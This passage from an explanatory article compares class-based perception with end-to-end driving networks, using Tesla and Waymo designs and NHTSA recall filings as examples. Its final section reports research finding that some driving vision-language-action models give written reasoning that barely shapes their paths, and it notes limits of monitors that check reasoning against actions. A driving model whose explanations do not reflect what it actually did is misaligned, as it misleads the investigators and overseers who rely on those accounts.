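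Full class labels did little better than no map on one measure and worse on the other. The results support grading obstacles by danger, but they don't show how much class matters to the grade. The study did not test a version of the risk map without the extra weight for pedestrians and cyclists, which would be needed to show this.

Like the cost-weighted labels discussed earlier, a risk score is also fixed before the planner has chosen a speed.

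### One network from cameras to steering

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has made the most direct case against passing on classes. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a talk at a computer vision conference, he said that the interface between perception and planning is ill-defined and can lose critical information, and that carrying uncertainty through the whole system is very hard. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), he said that engineers can technically put probability distributions on the interface, but he doubted that this works very well in practice.

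Tesla instead uses one large network that takes in camera video, navigation, the car's own motion and other data, and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input amounts to about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network has to reduce to two tokens.

Information theory supports part of his argument. Let f be a network's internal features, p a class distribution computed from them, and A the best action. Then

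I(A; p) ≤ I(A; f)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Computing p from f can't add information, so a planner that reads the features has at least as much to work with as one that reads the class distribution, and usually far more. Two people at the kerb might both have a pedestrian probability of 0.95, although one is stepping out while looking at a phone and the other is chatting with their back to the road. Elluswamy showed a Tesla waiting for the last of a group of chickens to cross, and another reversing and driving around some geese that were resting on the road. The label "bird" would not have separated the two cases.

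But the inequality only concerns what information is available, and a network can still use that information badly. Suppose 100 blurred shapes look identical to the cameras, and 90 are signs and 10 are pedestrians. The human drivers in the training data saw well enough to tell them apart, so they kept their speed for the signs and braked hard for the pedestrians, and none of them slowed down as a precaution. A network that learns to copy the most likely human action will keep its speed for all 100. Under the invented penalties used earlier, keeping speed has an expected penalty of 10, compared with 2.8 for slowing down.

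Keeping the uncertainty inside the network therefore doesn't guarantee a cautious response. Reinforcement learning, in which a network drives in simulation and is penalised for crashes, could teach it to respond cautiously. Waymo describes using reinforcement learning for training, and Elluswamy presents Tesla's simulator as a tool for it.

In 2017, McAllister and colleagues recommended both passing on uncertainty and training the whole chain together. They wrote that a perception network trained alone might give as much weight to outlining the clouds as to finding the vehicle immediately ahead. They also recommended readable side outputs at each major stage, including semantic segmentation. One of them, Alex Kendall, also led the Bayesian SegNet work. He now runs Wayve, which trains a single network for the whole driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving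 systems are more similar than people think*.

### What deployed systems still report

End-to-end systems can still produce readable outputs. Elluswamy said in 2025 that engineers can prompt Tesla's network for 3D occupancy, objects, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, and can ask it in plain language why it made a decision. These outputs help with training and debugging, but he said the control actions are the only output that matters in the car.

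Waymo gives explicit objects a larger role. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one part combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects, semantic attributes and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns. A vision-language model, which handles images and text, adds information about rare situations. It might recognise a burning vehicle and prompt the car to turn around even though the lane is clear. A decoder uses these outputs to predict what other road users will do and plan a path. Waymo trains the parts together, so the design is also end-to-end in that sense.

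It is unclear from these accounts whether either company's system passes on an object's class as one label or as a set of probabilities. Even if Waymo's system passes on a single label, its embeddings could still carry uncertainty about the class in a form that no engineer has named.

Some research systems remove even more structure. *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025) compresses the camera images into a small set of learned tokens without first building an overhead map or a voxel grid. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) also compresses the images, but its network scores each candidate path on qualities people can interpret, such as safety and efficiency, and such a planner can report that a path is dangerous without identifying the cause.

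### Four things at the roadside

A pedestrian standing at the kerb is the hardest case for class-free forecasting, because their measured speed is the same as a signpost's. A car at 15 metres per second reaches someone 40 metres ahead in about 2.7 seconds, and in that time the person can walk about 3.7 metres. A class-free planner could assume that any stationary object might start walking, but then it would have to slow down for every post and litter bin within 3.7 metres of its path.

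Even the risk map relies on class to distinguish a person standing still from a static obstacle. It counts an object as moving only above 0.5 metres per second, so a person standing still scores as a static obstacle, plus whatever the "pedestrian" class adds. An end-to-end network must still learn that something shaped like a person can walk and a signpost can't, though it doesn't need a "pedestrian" label to do so.

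Class-free methods do better with a person pushing a bicycle. "Pedestrian" and "bicycle" are both correct for part of what the camera sees, so a distribution that treats them as mutually exclusive describes the scene badly. Once the person is moving, half a second of tracking predicts their path better than either label does. The harm from a collision is also about the same whichever label the system assigns. Right of way may still differ, because many countries treat someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and someone riding it as a vehicle.

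An occupancy map does not include rules of this kind, such as when to wait for a school bus, unless someone adds them. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted the arm. Treating the bus as a large obstacle would not capture the duty to wait. The class "bus" would not be enough either, because that duty also depends on the signals.

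A cyclist pictured on a sign poses the reverse problem. A camera network might reasonably give the picture a high cyclist probability, and a planner that relied on it might slow down for the sign. Lidar would show a flat, stationary object. A class-free planner would stay clear of the post and ignore the picture, which is the right response to the obstacle but discards the sign's meaning. If the sign warns of cyclists ahead, the car should be prepared for them. Camera-only occupancy is less reliable here than lidar because it has to infer depth from the same image that contains the misleading picture. Duan and colleagues list depth ambiguity among the main weaknesses of camera-based occupancy.

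A roadside pole should be the easiest of the four, since it won't move and the car has to avoid it whatever it is called. Yet a Waymo car hit one in the Phoenix collision described earlier. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo submitted, has a field for the cause, and the entry is "NR", for "not reported". Its description of the defect lists four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

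- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The filing doesn't mention the pole's class or any class probability, so it isn't evidence that a class report would have prevented the collision. A rule to avoid anything solid would not have needed a damage score. But a car needs some way to recognise things it can safely drive over. *AutoOcc* (2025) similarly argues that collapsed poles and plastic sheets on the road shouldn't share the label "others", because they call for different driving.

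Class-free driving also depends on detecting that space is occupied. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions 16 collisions between Waymo cars and chains, gates and similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024. It attributes them to how the software detected or responded to the objects, without separating the two, and again lists the cause as not reported. A thin chain fills very little of a voxel, so an occupancy network could easily miss it.

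### Inspecting a class report after a crash

Another advantage of an explicit report is that people can read it. McAllister and colleagues wanted readable outputs partly so that insurers and courts could review a car's decisions when something goes wrong. If a log shows that a car put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.4% half a second before hitting one, investigators should look at perception, but if the probability was 40%, they should look at the planner.

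Waymo makes a similar argument against its competitors. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system makes decisions. Waymo has a commercial interest in the alternative, as Tesla does in end-to-end driving.

A log helps outsiders only if they can get it, and the two recall filings with no reported cause show how little may reach the public. Outsiders also can't infer what a car's perception system reports from its official level of automation. As McAllister and colleagues explain, SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels, focuses on how much a human has to do.

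The more serious objection is that a readable output may have little to do with how the car drives. If a network computes class probabilities in one branch and steering in another, the log could show "pedestrian 0.40" while the steering depended on something else.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this with written explanations, using four models that describe their reasoning in words before producing a path. The researchers edited the text, for example by replacing a statement that the car will stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk with one that the way is clear, and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording and compared the rest with the effect of blanking the cameras.

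For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the text's meaning moved the path only about 3% as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16% as much, so the text's presence mattered more than its meaning. Changes in meaning had a larger effect on NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, at 14 to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking every camera is a drastic change, so 19% is not negligible. In that model, negating the stated decision moved the end of the path by about two metres on average.

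Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model went in the direction it had stated. On one dataset, AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, but changing the content of its text had little effect on its path, so its explanations mostly described the path accurately without doing much to produce it. Alpamayo-1.5 matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes. That figure may overstate the mismatch, because the test looked at which side the path ended on, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right.

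The same problem could affect class probabilities, though none of these tests involved them. In *Hint-AD*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) call explanations "declarative" when they are not grounded in the driving system's intermediate outputs. A class report that the planner never reads would be declarative in much the same way.

One remedy is to use the reported objects outside the main network. At Waymo, a separate onboard layer uses explicit objects and attributes to check each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The reported objects can then change what the car does even if the main network doesn't use them. But like a planner, the check could miss a possible pedestrian if it receives only the top label.

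Researchers are also building monitors for written reasoning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to check, while the car is driving, whether a model's path matches its reasoning. Such a check will miss a mistaken class if both the reasoning and the path depend on it, because the two will still match. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guaranteed limits on driving still come mainly from rule-based software outside these models.

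Engineers can test whether a class report matters by changing it, as Ivanovic and colleagues did with HAICU. In an end-to-end network, they would have to change the image. Manalu and colleagues did this by erasing objects cited in the models' explanations of their actions. The new explanations no longer mentioned the erased objects, but the new paths did not always match them. A similar test could replace a pedestrian at the kerb with a signpost of the same size and measure whether the reported class probabilities and the car's speed change together.
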